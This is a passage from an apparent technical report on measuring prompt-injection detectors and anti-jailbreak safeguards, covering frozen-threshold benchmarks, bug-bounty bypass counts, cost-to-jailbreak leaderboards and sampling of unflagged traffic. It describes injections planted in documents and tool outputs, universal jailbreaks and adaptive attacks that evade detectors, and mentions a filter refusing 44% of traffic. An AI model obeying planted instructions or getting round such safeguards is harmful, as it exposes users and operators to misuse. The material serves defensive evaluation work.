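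Removing known attack texts from a test set is not enough to make the test independent. PIGuard had trained on 53 of the attacks in a collection of 62, but only as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside the output of an agent's tools, it caught 52% of those it had trained on and 56% of those it hadn't. Only nine attacks were new to it, so the comparison is rough, but having seen the wording did not appear to help. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both agent benchmarks, had trained on agent-style inputs. An audit found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training sources most likely to contain them. A team choosing a detector should ask what form its training examples took as well as which attacks they contained.

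### Freezing the threshold

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining the detector many times, which a company can't do with a detector it buys or downloads. The company can instead set the threshold on one dataset and test the detector on others without changing it. This is closer to real use, where nobody resets the threshold each time an unfamiliar attack arrives.

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, did this with three released prompt-injection detectors: ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. Biswas set each detector's threshold at the score that only 1% of 399 harmless prompts exceeded, then applied it unchanged in five test conditions. One condition used the same dataset used to set the thresholds, and another contained only harmless prompts. The table gives the miss rates in the four conditions with attacks, with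 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of attack | Number of attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections (threshold dataset) | 263 | 55% (48–61) | 53% (47–59) | 84% (79–88) |
| Harmful content planted in documents | 60 | 65% (53–77) | 22% (12–33) | 90% (82–97) |
| Task-changing instructions planted in documents | 150 | 69% (62–77) | 69% (62–77) | 97% (93–99) |
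| Jailbreaks | 396 | 14% (10–17) | 1% (0–2) | 8% (6–11) |

The miss rates range from 0.01 to 0.97. Every detector missed more than half the attacks even on the dataset used to set the threshold, so the change of dataset explains only some of the misses. All three detectors were good at detecting jailbreaks but much worse at detecting injections.

Some rows have few attacks, so their miss rates are imprecise. With 60 planted attacks, the larger Prompt Guard's true miss rate could plausibly be from 12% to 33%. The 150 task-changing instructions are five types with 30 examples each. The detector missed 25 of the 30 examples of one type, which is consistent with a true miss rate from about 66% to 93%. The published intervals also leave out uncertainty in the threshold. Only about four of the 399 harmless prompts scored above the threshold, so a slightly different sample of harmless prompts could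 have moved it and changed every miss rate in the column.

The frozen thresholds also failed to hold false positives at 1%.

| Harmless items | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 399 prompts used to set the threshold | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 778 documents | 40% | 15% | 3% |
| 398 prompts from the jailbreak dataset | 1% | 17% | 20% |
| 339 prompts with words common in attacks | 46% | 19% | 13% |

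The miss rates are meaningful only alongside these false-alarm rates. The larger Prompt Guard missed 22% of harmful content in documents, but it flagged 15% of the harmless documents. When Biswas reset its threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless documents, it missed 68% of the harmful content. ProtectAI v2 missed 98% after the same adjustment.

A threshold set on curated prompts can also produce too many false positives on real users' prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on 200 curated instructions, allowing 5% false positives. At those thresholds, the detector MTK flagged 12% to 27% of prompts that people had typed into a public chatbot, depending on which language model's signals it read. With Llama-2, MTK caught about 97% of jailbreaks at the curated threshold, averaged over twelve families, but much of that recall came from exceeding the 5% limit on false positives.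 Setting the threshold on real users' prompts instead lowered recall to 57%, the figure in the last section's table.

### Near-certain misses and healthy calibration

Many services use a detector's score as well as its decision. A team might send items with middling scores to a reviewer and let low-scoring items through. That works only if missed attacks tend to have middling scores. Biswas proposed a measure called severity to check this. If the detector misses *m* attacks and gives the *i*th one a score *p<sub>i</sub>*, severity is the average distance of those scores from 1:

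*S* = (1 / *m*) × Σ (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)

If three missed attacks score 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06, severity is (0.99 + 0.98 + 0.94) / 3 = 0.97. Biswas reported severity only for tests with at least ten misses, where it was always between 0.99 and 1.00.

A low threshold makes high severity unavoidable, so that result is less striking. A missed attack must score below the threshold *t*, so its severity must be above 1 − *t*. The larger Prompt Guard's threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed had a severity above 0.996. Biswas acknowledged this and checked the scores themselves. Missed attacks scored between about 0.001 and 0.007 on average, or two to thirty times below the relevant detector's threshold. A reviewer who read only items just under the threshold would therefore probably find few of the misses.

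A standard check on scores can fail to reveal this. A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often items turn out to be attacks, so about 10% of items scored 0.1 are attacks. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups items into bins by score and averages the gaps between each bin's average score and its actual share of attacks, weighting each bin by its number of items.

Biswas proved that this average can be low even when a detector is almost certain that the attacks it misses are harmless. Suppose *m* missed attacks among *N* items all score at most *e*, where *e* is close to zero. Each miss has a severity of at least 1 − *e*, but together they can add at most *m* / *N* to the pooled calibration error. As the number of harmless items grows, *m* / *N* shrinks towards zero while the severity stays the same. On a service with 10 million requests, 100 missed attacks could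 add at most 0.00001.

The larger Prompt Guard, for example, had a pooled calibration error of only 0.062 on harmful content planted in documents, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.907. The pooled error could be this low because only 60 of the 838 items (7%) were attacks. Even if the detector had scored every attack at zero, the attacks would have added at most 0.072 to the pooled error.

The 0.907 is the average distance from 1 over all 60 attacks, including those the detector caught, so the attacks' average score was only 0.093. At most 19% of them can have scored 0.5 or higher, so a threshold of 0.5 would have missed at least 81%. But a high figure doesn't prove that the scores are wrong as probabilities. A detector that gave every request a score equal to the true attack rate would be perfectly calibrated, and if attacks were rare, its error on attacks would be close to 1. The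 figure is best used alongside the miss rate, as a measure of how low attacks score.

### A blind spot that three detectors shared

Outside the threshold dataset, all three detectors had their highest miss rate on instructions that change how a model does its task without asking for anything obviously harmful, such as an instruction in an email to answer in another language. Controlled tests suggested that the detectors respond more to harmful wording than to the presence of an instruction where none belongs. Biswas also found that automatically rewording attacks raised the miss rates further.

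Biswas also tested whether the attacks worked, by running the planted instructions from both document conditions against two small open models. About two in five succeeded. The success rate was similar for caught and missed attacks, so the detectors weren't missing only weak ones.

Three detectors are a small sample, especially since two come from the same company, and all the planted instructions came from BIPIA. Biswas added a fourth detector, a general language model asked to judge each input. At its frozen threshold, it missed 81% of the task-changing instructions, but its AUROC on them was 0.91, compared with 0.42 to 0.63 for the other three detectors. A better threshold would therefore let it catch many of the instructions it missed, while the other detectors need different training.

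Newer detectors can avoid the blind spot. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also breaks down BIPIA's results by the attacker's goal. Sheltron, a 2026 detector trained on agent-style inputs, caught 87% of instructions that change how the model answers the user's request. But nearly every detector missed most instructions to carry out an unrelated, harmless task. The exception was PIGuard, which had been trained on BIPIA and caught 93% of them. The next best caught 39%, and no other detector exceeded 20%.

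Biswas left such instructions out of the test, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to give a low score to a request to recommend a book. *Passing the Test You Trained On* counts them as injections because an outsider is still redirecting the agent. Both positions are reasonable, but they produce very different recall figures for the same detector. A benchmark record therefore needs to state which instructions counted as attacks.

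### Changes of subject and format

An unfamiliar dataset usually differs from the training data in several ways at once, but *PIDS-Bench* separates changes of subject from changes of format. Its subject test has 250 injections and 250 harmless items in each of four fields. The table shows results for two detectors trained on general text: DistilBERT, a small language model adapted for the job, and a simpler classifier based on word frequencies.

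| Subject | DistilBERT recall | DistilBERT false-positive rate | Word-frequency recall | Word-frequency false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT lost more than half its recall on code, and both detectors flagged about a quarter of harmless legal texts. DistilBERT's averages over the four subjects, 86% recall and a 7% false-positive rate, would therefore be a poor guide for either a coding service or a legal-advice service. Its recall on code and its false-positive rate on legal text are also imprecise, with standard deviations of 15 and 20 percentage points over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

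Changing the format mainly raised false positives. *PIDS-Bench* takes 333 harmless prompts and presents each as a structured data field, surrounded by other text, and after an official-looking opening. DeBERTa, the strongest of the detectors trained for the benchmark, flagged 81% of these reformatted prompts, compared with 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts. The format explains only part of the increase, because the 333 prompts came from a set chosen to resemble attacks, and DeBERTa already flagged 38% of that set in its original form. *PIDS-Bench* presents such rates as signs of sensitivity and warns against using them to predict false positives in a deployed system.

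Format can also cause detectors to flag plainly harmless text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo and 67% in a second agent benchmark. Many of these outputs were routine records and confirmations. If each flag stopped the agent, the detector would have interrupted 69% of the AgentDojo tasks even with no attacker present.

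A new format can also lower recall. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) gives detectors the same web pages in different formats, with the full injection kept in each. Recall was about 14 to 16 percentage points lower when the pages were in Markdown, a plain-text format with simple layout marks. A service that changes how it converts web pages into text should therefore re-test its detector, even if neither the detector nor the attacks have changed.

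### What to record from a benchmark test

Benchmarks are better at finding weaknesses than at confirming strengths. If a detector misses most of one type of attack in a fair test, the team knows what to improve. High recall is weaker evidence, as PIGuard's results show. Even the ranking of detectors may not carry over from one benchmark to another. Across the fifteen detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, the rank correlation between recall on BIPIA and on AgentDojo was 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Between the two agent benchmarks, it was 0.28. False-positive rates were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks.

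A benchmark can't measure recall on live traffic, because that depends on which attacks people send. The larger Prompt Guard caught 99% of the jailbreaks in Biswas's test and 31% of the task-changing instructions. Its recall would be 92% if live attacks were nine-tenths jailbreaks and one-tenth task-changing instructions, and 38% if those proportions were reversed. Combining all 869 attacks from the four tests gives 70%, but that figure depends on the mix of attack types in the datasets. Even if a team knew the right proportions, live attacks of each type could be harder to detect than the benchmark's.

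The record should therefore give recall separately for each type of attack, with the number of attacks and a confidence interval. It should also state the threshold, the data used to choose it, and whether it was frozen before the test. Otherwise a later tester can't tell whether recall rose because the detector improved or because somebody lowered the threshold. To estimate a recall of about 80% to within five percentage points, a team needs around 250 attacks of that type. With only 60, an apparent rise from 78% to 85% would mean the detector caught four more attacks.

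Measuring false positives requires separate test sets of the kinds of harmless material that the service handles, drawn from sources the detector's developers didn't imitate in training. In *PIDS-Bench*, adding 419 harmless, attack-like examples to DeBERTa's training data cut false positives from 48% to 0.1% on test prompts written in a similar way, but left the rate at 31% on comparable prompts from public collections. A team that tested only on the first group would have missed the false positives that remained on the second.

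## Tests with attackers who adapt to the detector

A benchmark's attacks are fixed before the test begins, but a real attacker who is blocked can use each response to revise the prompt and try again. Recall on a fixed set is therefore a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will get through. A more useful test measures how many hours, attempts or dollars a bypass takes, and how much harmful help the attacker gets from it.

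### Why recall on a fixed set doesn't carry over

Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% on a fixed test set. If each new attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker would have a 51% chance of at least one success in 14 attempts (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>) and a 95% chance in 60. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who resends near-copies of one prompt will probably do worse than this, while someone who learns from each block may do much better. The outcome also depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. Suspending accounts after a few flags makes further attempts harder. Only logging the flags doesn't, but it also gives the attacker no hint about what to change.

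Researchers working on image classifiers faced this problem before language models were common. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who uses knowledge of how it works. It also recommends scoring each item by the best attack against it. If three attacks each succeed on a different 10% of requests, the detector's average recall is 90%, but an attacker who tries all three succeeds on 30%. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats a test with attackers who don't know about the defence as only a sanity check. If adaptive attackers do hardly better, it takes this as a sign that the adaptive attack was probably badly designed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly criticises many academic tests of prompt-injection defences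 for using attacks that don't respond to the defence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly. But over several generations of models, the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area. A pass-or-fail test would have missed this improvement because every system would have failed.

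### From effort to risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written partly by staff of the UK institute, proposes a way to estimate risk from the effort testers spend evading safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get them answered. A curve for each tester then shows how many requests they have fulfilled after a given time spent evading safeguards.

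The next step is to estimate how many attackers would spend that much time. If a harmful project needs *r* requests and an attacker can use *Q* answers a day, it takes *r* / *Q* days without safeguards. With safeguards it takes *r* / *Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time spent evading them. For example, 300 requests at ten a day take 30 days, and 60 days of evasion would extend that to 90. If half of would-be attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth for 90, the safeguards would deter four-fifths of those who might otherwise have finished. Clymer and colleagues, who call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, have experts estimate how long attackers would persist.

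An attack that gets past a detector can also make the model's answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another, so an attacker using either would in effect have had help from a much weaker model. But a service can't count on this loss. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, as reported in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, describes universal jailbreaks that appeared to preserve the model's performance on public hacking benchmarks. Testers should therefore record how the answers obtained through a bypass compare with an unguarded model's.

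### What a count of bypasses can show

Suppose 20 testers each spend 50 hours and together find 4 bypasses. That is 4 bypasses in 1,000 hours, or one per 250 hours. If bypasses turn up independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected count is about 1.1 to 10.2, so the true average could be anywhere from one bypass per 98 hours to one per 920.

Now suppose the testers find no bypasses in 1,000 hours. If the true rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of finding none in *T* hours is e<sup>−*λT*</sup>, which is 5% when *λT* is about 3. The team can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 per 1,000 hours, which means that testers like these would need at least 330 hours on average to find a bypass.

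The test doesn't show that no bypass exists. If 10,000 equally skilled people each tried for ten hours, they could find as many as 300 bypasses, and that would still be consistent with the test result. If one of them published a universal jailbreak, later attackers would need almost no effort.

Assuming a constant rate is also doubtful, because testers differ in skill. Counting people instead of hours is a useful check. If none of 20 testers succeeds, up to 14% of similar people might still succeed in the same time. The record should give both the number of testers and the hours they spent. It should also separate the total hours per bypass from the hours the successful tester spent, which can be far lower because they leave out everyone who failed.

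### Anthropic's bounty programmes

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's filters with a bounty programme that paid outsiders for bypasses. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Testers had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

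None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. By the calculation above, a universal jailbreak would take similar testers at least 1,600 hours on average, or 1,100 if the lowest estimate of the hours these testers worked is right. The choice of questions mattered a great deal, since more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest.

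The filter in that test refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable. A later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals and 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But Sharma and colleagues tested this version only with automated attacks, so the human test results and the low refusal rate come from different versions of the filter. They also ran a sample of the human testers' old prompts against an improved filter. It blocked more of them, but they cautioned that nobody had been trying to beat that filter.

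Cunningham and colleagues report bounty results for four later designs. The "last generation" design filters prompts and answers separately, while the "exchange" design checks each answer together with its prompt. The two-stage design sends only suspicious exchanges to a filter that needs more compute. The production design also has two stages, but uses a probe of the model's internal signals for the first. A bypass counts as high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The 95% confidence intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming independent attempts.

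| Design | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Bypasses per million attempts | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

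The cost reduction is large and clear. The evidence that the production design is harder to bypass than the last generation is weaker, because their intervals overlap. If the two were equally hard to bypass, the production test would still have produced at most one of their 14 combined bypasses about 15% of the time. The three newer designs together had 8 bypasses in 993,000 attempts. If they were no harder to bypass than the last generation, a count that low would occur only about 5% of the time, so as a group they probably are harder to bypass.

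The tests also differed in ways that the intervals don't capture. Before testing the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions and raised the top reward to $35,000. The filters also protected different Claude models.

The refusal rates also need careful interpretation. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production design's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own last-generation system refused only 0.073% of requests, and two of the newer designs refused fewer than the production one. On a service with 10 million requests a day, a 0.05% rate means 5,000 refusals a day, some of them presumably correct.

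Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the production design, and the person who found its one high-risk bypass needed 30 hours. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions, which implies that similar testers would need at least 580 hours on average to find one. That is a weaker assurance than the 2025 programme gave, because the testers spent less time. Such assurances have limits, as the two-stage design shows. Its bounty also produced no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

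### Putting a price on a bypass

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, measures in dollars how hard safeguards are to bypass. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) tested the complete safeguards of several companies' models, including the models' own refusals. The tests used 1,000 random combinations of known attack techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one subject area.

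| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The expert succeeded about 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so a measure of attack effort is of little use without a description of the testers. The success counts may also be too low, because the automated grader missed about 24% of the successful answers that people had identified in a validation sample.

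The estimated dollar cost of an attack depends heavily on how the attacker is assumed to search. For cyberattack requests to Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at $24. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply before confirming one, and $954 for an attacker who skips the screening. The ranking of the models held up when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, so it is more reliable than the dollar estimates. Those estimates also include what the company charges per query. Halving that charge would make a model look half as hard to bypass even if its safeguards stayed the same, which is a good reason to record the number of queries as well.

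The $14,200 figure comes from the same reasoning as the zero-bypass example. It applies to an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, which leaves out methods that adjust to the target's responses because they cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues note that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The test therefore measures the effort an attacker needs with this toolkit, but not how well the defenses withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

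According to Penligent, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks reported to it, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. The institute's jailbreaks also worked on long tasks with tools, whereas FAR.AI tested only chat. Even so, finding no jailbreak with FAR.AI's toolkit is weak evidence that a skilled team would find none in the same number of hours.

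Public contests can add to this evidence. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a contest, relaunched in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. To calculate a rate from such a contest, a reader also needs to know how many attempts the people who won nothing made and how many hours they spent.

### Setting up a test and stating its claim

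The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends starting with a written requirement that names the misuse to prevent, the kind of attacker and any assumptions. The developer then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments and explains why this is enough. The institute advises having outsiders gather or review the evidence.

For the worked example with no bypasses, a suitable claim would be: "Twenty experienced testers spent 1,000 hours on this version and found no universal jailbreak for these requests, so similar testers would need at least 330 hours on average to find one." The claim does not cover other requests or more skilled attackers, and it no longer applies once the safeguards change.

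The test should cover the complete service. In the 2025 bounty, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software fault that retraining the filter wouldn't have fixed. The fault let testers receive a little more text after the filter had flagged an answer.

Account bans are harder to include in these tests because banned testers stop producing data. Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have been banned and adding a time penalty. The size of the penalty depends on how long it takes to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

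Testing should continue after release, when many more people can look for bypasses and share them. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* suggests continuous evaluation or a standing bounty. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer has one month to respond to rising risk. In their simulation of a sudden universal jailbreak, risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, but they acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms an attacker could cause within days.

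### Whether paid testers resemble real attackers

Paid testers may be less skilled than the most dangerous attackers, give up sooner, or stop once they qualify for a reward. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge the last problem in their own study, where the bounty paid for answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, so testers had little reason to look for better ones.

Clymer and colleagues reply that testers don't have to resemble attackers, as long as they are at least as capable and motivated. The test then gives a cautious estimate, because real attackers would need more effort than the testers did. To make it plausible that testers meet this condition, the developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays bonuses for success and drops those who perform much worse than the rest. Testers hold no shares in the company. They can search for months and buy jailbreaks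 on black markets, and experts adjust the results for illegal methods that testers can't use.

This is a good answer for the attackers in the example, individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It doesn't extend to a well-funded criminal group or a government, whose staff may be better than anyone the developer can hire. A service with millions of users may also attract a few people more skilled than any of its testers. Clymer and colleagues deal with this partly by having testers watch for jailbreaks that others publish or sell. If a working jailbreak goes on sale for $500, that price is a better estimate of what a bypass costs a novice than the hours testers spent looking for their own.

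## Sampling live traffic to estimate attacks and misses

Paid testers can show how hard a detector is to get past, but not how many people get past it on an ordinary day. To estimate that, a service has to look for attacks in the traffic its detector didn't flag. The simplest way is to review a random sample of that traffic, but when attacks are rare, the sample has to be very large.

### Reviewing a random sample

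The example service in the mathematical section received 10 million requests a day and flagged 10,899 of them, including 900 attacks. That left 9,989,101 unflagged requests. Based on the flags alone, any number of these could have been attacks, so recall could have been anywhere from 0.01% to 100%.

If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests and find no attacks, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 10,000 unflagged requests are attacks. In general, the limit is 3/*n* after *n* reviews without an attack. This rule of three also applies to testers who find no bypass. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication and might conclude that it didn't happen.

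With 10,000 reviews, the limit is 0.03%, or about 3,000 of the unflagged requests. Recall could be as low as 900 / 3,900, or 23%. That is a weak guarantee, though far better than 0.01%. A stronger one needs many more reviews:

| Lowest recall the team wants to allow | Most misses that permits | Reviews needed, if they turn up no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 900 | 33,000 |
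| 80% | 225 | 133,000 |
| 90% | 100 | 300,000 |

Even these numbers are optimistic, because they apply only if the reviewers find no misses. If the detector's recall is 90%, there are 100 misses a day, and a sample of 300,000 requests would contain three of them on average. The reviewers would have only a 5% chance of finding none. To estimate the number of misses to within 50%, they would need to read about 1.3 million requests.

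Finding even one attack in a small sample greatly changes the estimate. If the 10,000 reviews turn up one attack, the best estimate is about 1,000 misses, with a 95% confidence interval from 25 to 5,600. Recall could then be anywhere from 14% to 97%. The team could review 10,000 requests a day and combine a month of results, but that gives a monthly average, which could obscure a week when the detector missed more attacks than usual.

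Researchers often use the wrong name for the share of misses in a sample of traffic that a detector passed. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) describes a language model that searched AI agents' posts for personal information about the agents' owners. Human annotators read 361 posts that the model had passed and found six that it should have caught. The paper calls this share (6 / 361, or 1.7%) the false-negative rate, but that term means the share of real disclosures that the model missed. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports four toxic conversations among 4,800 that a language model had labelled harmless, and also calls that share, 0.083% (95% confidence interval 0.023% to 0.213%), the false-negative rate.

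The share of unflagged requests that are attacks can be much lower than the false-negative rate. If the example service had 2,000 attacks and missed 1,100, only 0.011% of its unflagged requests would be attacks, but its false-negative rate would be 55%. To estimate recall from a sample of unflagged requests, the team has to multiply the share that are attacks by the total number of unflagged requests. This gives the estimated number of missed attacks. Recall is then the number of attacks caught divided by the sum of caught and missed attacks.

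### Drawing risky items more often

Reviewers find more attacks if they read the riskiest traffic more often than the rest. The difficulty is to do this without making attacks look more common than they are. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does it. The company wants to know what share of its users' views go to content that breaks a given policy. Its system has run every day for over a year and has six steps:

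1. Take a risk score *s* for each item from the company's existing safety models. An item without a score gets a stand-in, such as the day's median.
2. Give the item a weight, *w* = *C*<sup>*ν*</sup> × (*s*<sup>*γ*</sup> + *ε*), where *C* is its number of views and *ε* is a small positive number. Pinterest sets both exponents to 1, so the weight is roughly views times risk.
3. Divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. The result, *p*, is the item's chance of selection in a single draw.
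4. Draw the day's sample using those chances.
5. Have a language model label each drawn item against the written policy, with people checking some of the labels. The risk score plays no part in the label.
6. Divide each item's contribution to the estimate by its *p*.

If *Y* is 1 for an item that breaks the policy and 0 for one that doesn't, the estimated share of views is:

*θ* = Σ (*C<sub>i</sub>Y<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ (*C<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*)

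Both sums run over the sampled items. Dividing by *p* corrects for sampling risky items more often, since an item with ten times the usual chance of selection counts a tenth as much.

An AI service could set *C* to 1, so that every request counts equally. Suppose the example service has 100 misses, and 80 of them are among the 100,000 unflagged requests with the highest risk scores. The reviewers split their 10,000 reviews evenly between those requests and all the others.

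| Unflagged requests | Number | Reviews | Requests that each review represents | Real misses | Misses found on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk scores | 100,000 | 5,000 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| All others | 9,889,101 | 5,000 | 1,978 | 20 | 0.01 |

Reviewers would find an average of 0.1 misses a day in an unweighted sample of the same size, so weighting helps them find about 40 times as many. If they find four misses in a day, they estimate 4 × 20 = 80. On about one day in 100, they also find an attack among the other requests, which adds 1,978 to that day's estimate. The estimates average the correct 100 over many days, but on most days the estimate is too low.

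Weighting also raises the worst-case number of misses. If the reviewers find nothing in their 5,000 reviews of lower-risk requests, there could still be about 5,900 misses there by the rule of three, compared with 3,000 when they spread all 10,000 reviews evenly. The gain therefore depends on missed attacks having high risk scores. The detector's own score may be a bad choice, since the attacks missed in Biswas's benchmark tests scored far below the threshold. A score from a different source, such as the account's history, would probably work better. Keeping part of the review budget for an unweighted sample would also be sensible.

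#### Keeping every item's chance above zero

The *ε* in Pinterest's formula gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a risk score of zero. If the example team reviewed only the 100,000 riskiest requests, it would never count the other 20 misses, no matter how many days it continued. Reweighting couldn't correct for this, because the reviewers had no chance of seeing those requests.

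A tiny minimum chance of review meets the mathematical requirement but may not help much in practice. Dobi and colleagues' simulation sets this minimum, *ε*, to one in a million. If an attack's risk score were close to zero, reviewers might not draw it for years, and the estimate would be too low until they did. A team should set the minimum based on how many low-risk requests it will review each week.

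#### How much weighting helps, and when it fails

Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling by views and the risk score, instead of views alone, multiplied the share of sampled items that broke the policy by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 at the same labelling cost.

They tested stronger weighting in a simulation with 300,000 items, 0.5% of which broke the policy. Raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased violations from 0.5% to 1.9% of the sample and made the confidence interval 46% narrower. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At *γ* = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at *γ* = 1. Low-risk items were so rarely sampled that each one represented a very large number of others, and one or two of them could determine the estimate.

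A team can watch for this problem by calculating the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted items that would give the same precision:

ESS = (Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup> / Σ *a<sub>i</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, where *a<sub>i</sub>* = *C<sub>i</sub>* / *p<sub>i</sub>*

In the simulation, it was 43% of the actual sample at *γ* = 1, 8% at *γ* = 2 and 1% at *γ* = 4. Dobi and colleagues recommend the smallest *γ* that finds enough violations. The worst design in their simulation found the most violations, so a high count doesn't by itself show that a sample is good.

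They also made the risk score less accurate, as might happen when content changes. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but the intervals became 27% wider when the score deteriorated moderately and 63% wider when it deteriorated severely. This is useful for a service whose attackers change their methods, because an outdated score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

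#### What carries over to AI attacks

Pinterest uses its estimator to measure policy-violating content, but the same estimator works for attacks on AI systems because it only requires knowing each item's chance of selection. The 6-to-11-fold gain may not carry over, because it depends on how well Pinterest's models score its own content. Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether its violations are nearly as rare as one in 100,000.

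A reviewer can usually judge a picture by itself, but an attack spread over many requests may be invisible in any one of them. A service worried about such attacks should sample conversations or accounts rather than single requests, and it will need rules on who may read them.

Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs about 95% less than human review, and that their system can process more than a million items a day. A sample of 300,000 requests is therefore realistic if a language model does most of the labelling.

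### Dividing the traffic into groups

A weighted sample can, by chance, contain very little from one product or language. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, written at Amazon, combine weighting with fixed groups, called strata. Each group gets a share of the labels equal to its share of the traffic. Within a group, the sampler draws risky items more often and reweights them as Pinterest does. The overall error rate is then the average of the group estimates, weighted by group size:

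*E* = Σ *W<sub>j</sub>* × *E<sub>j</sub>*

Here *W<sub>j</sub>* is group *j*'s share of all items and *E<sub>j</sub>* is its reweighted error rate. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro compared designs by relative efficiency, which is the mean squared error of plain random sampling divided by the mean squared error of the design. An efficiency of 6 means random sampling would need about six times as many labels for the same precision.

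| Dataset | Labels | Groups only | Weighting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
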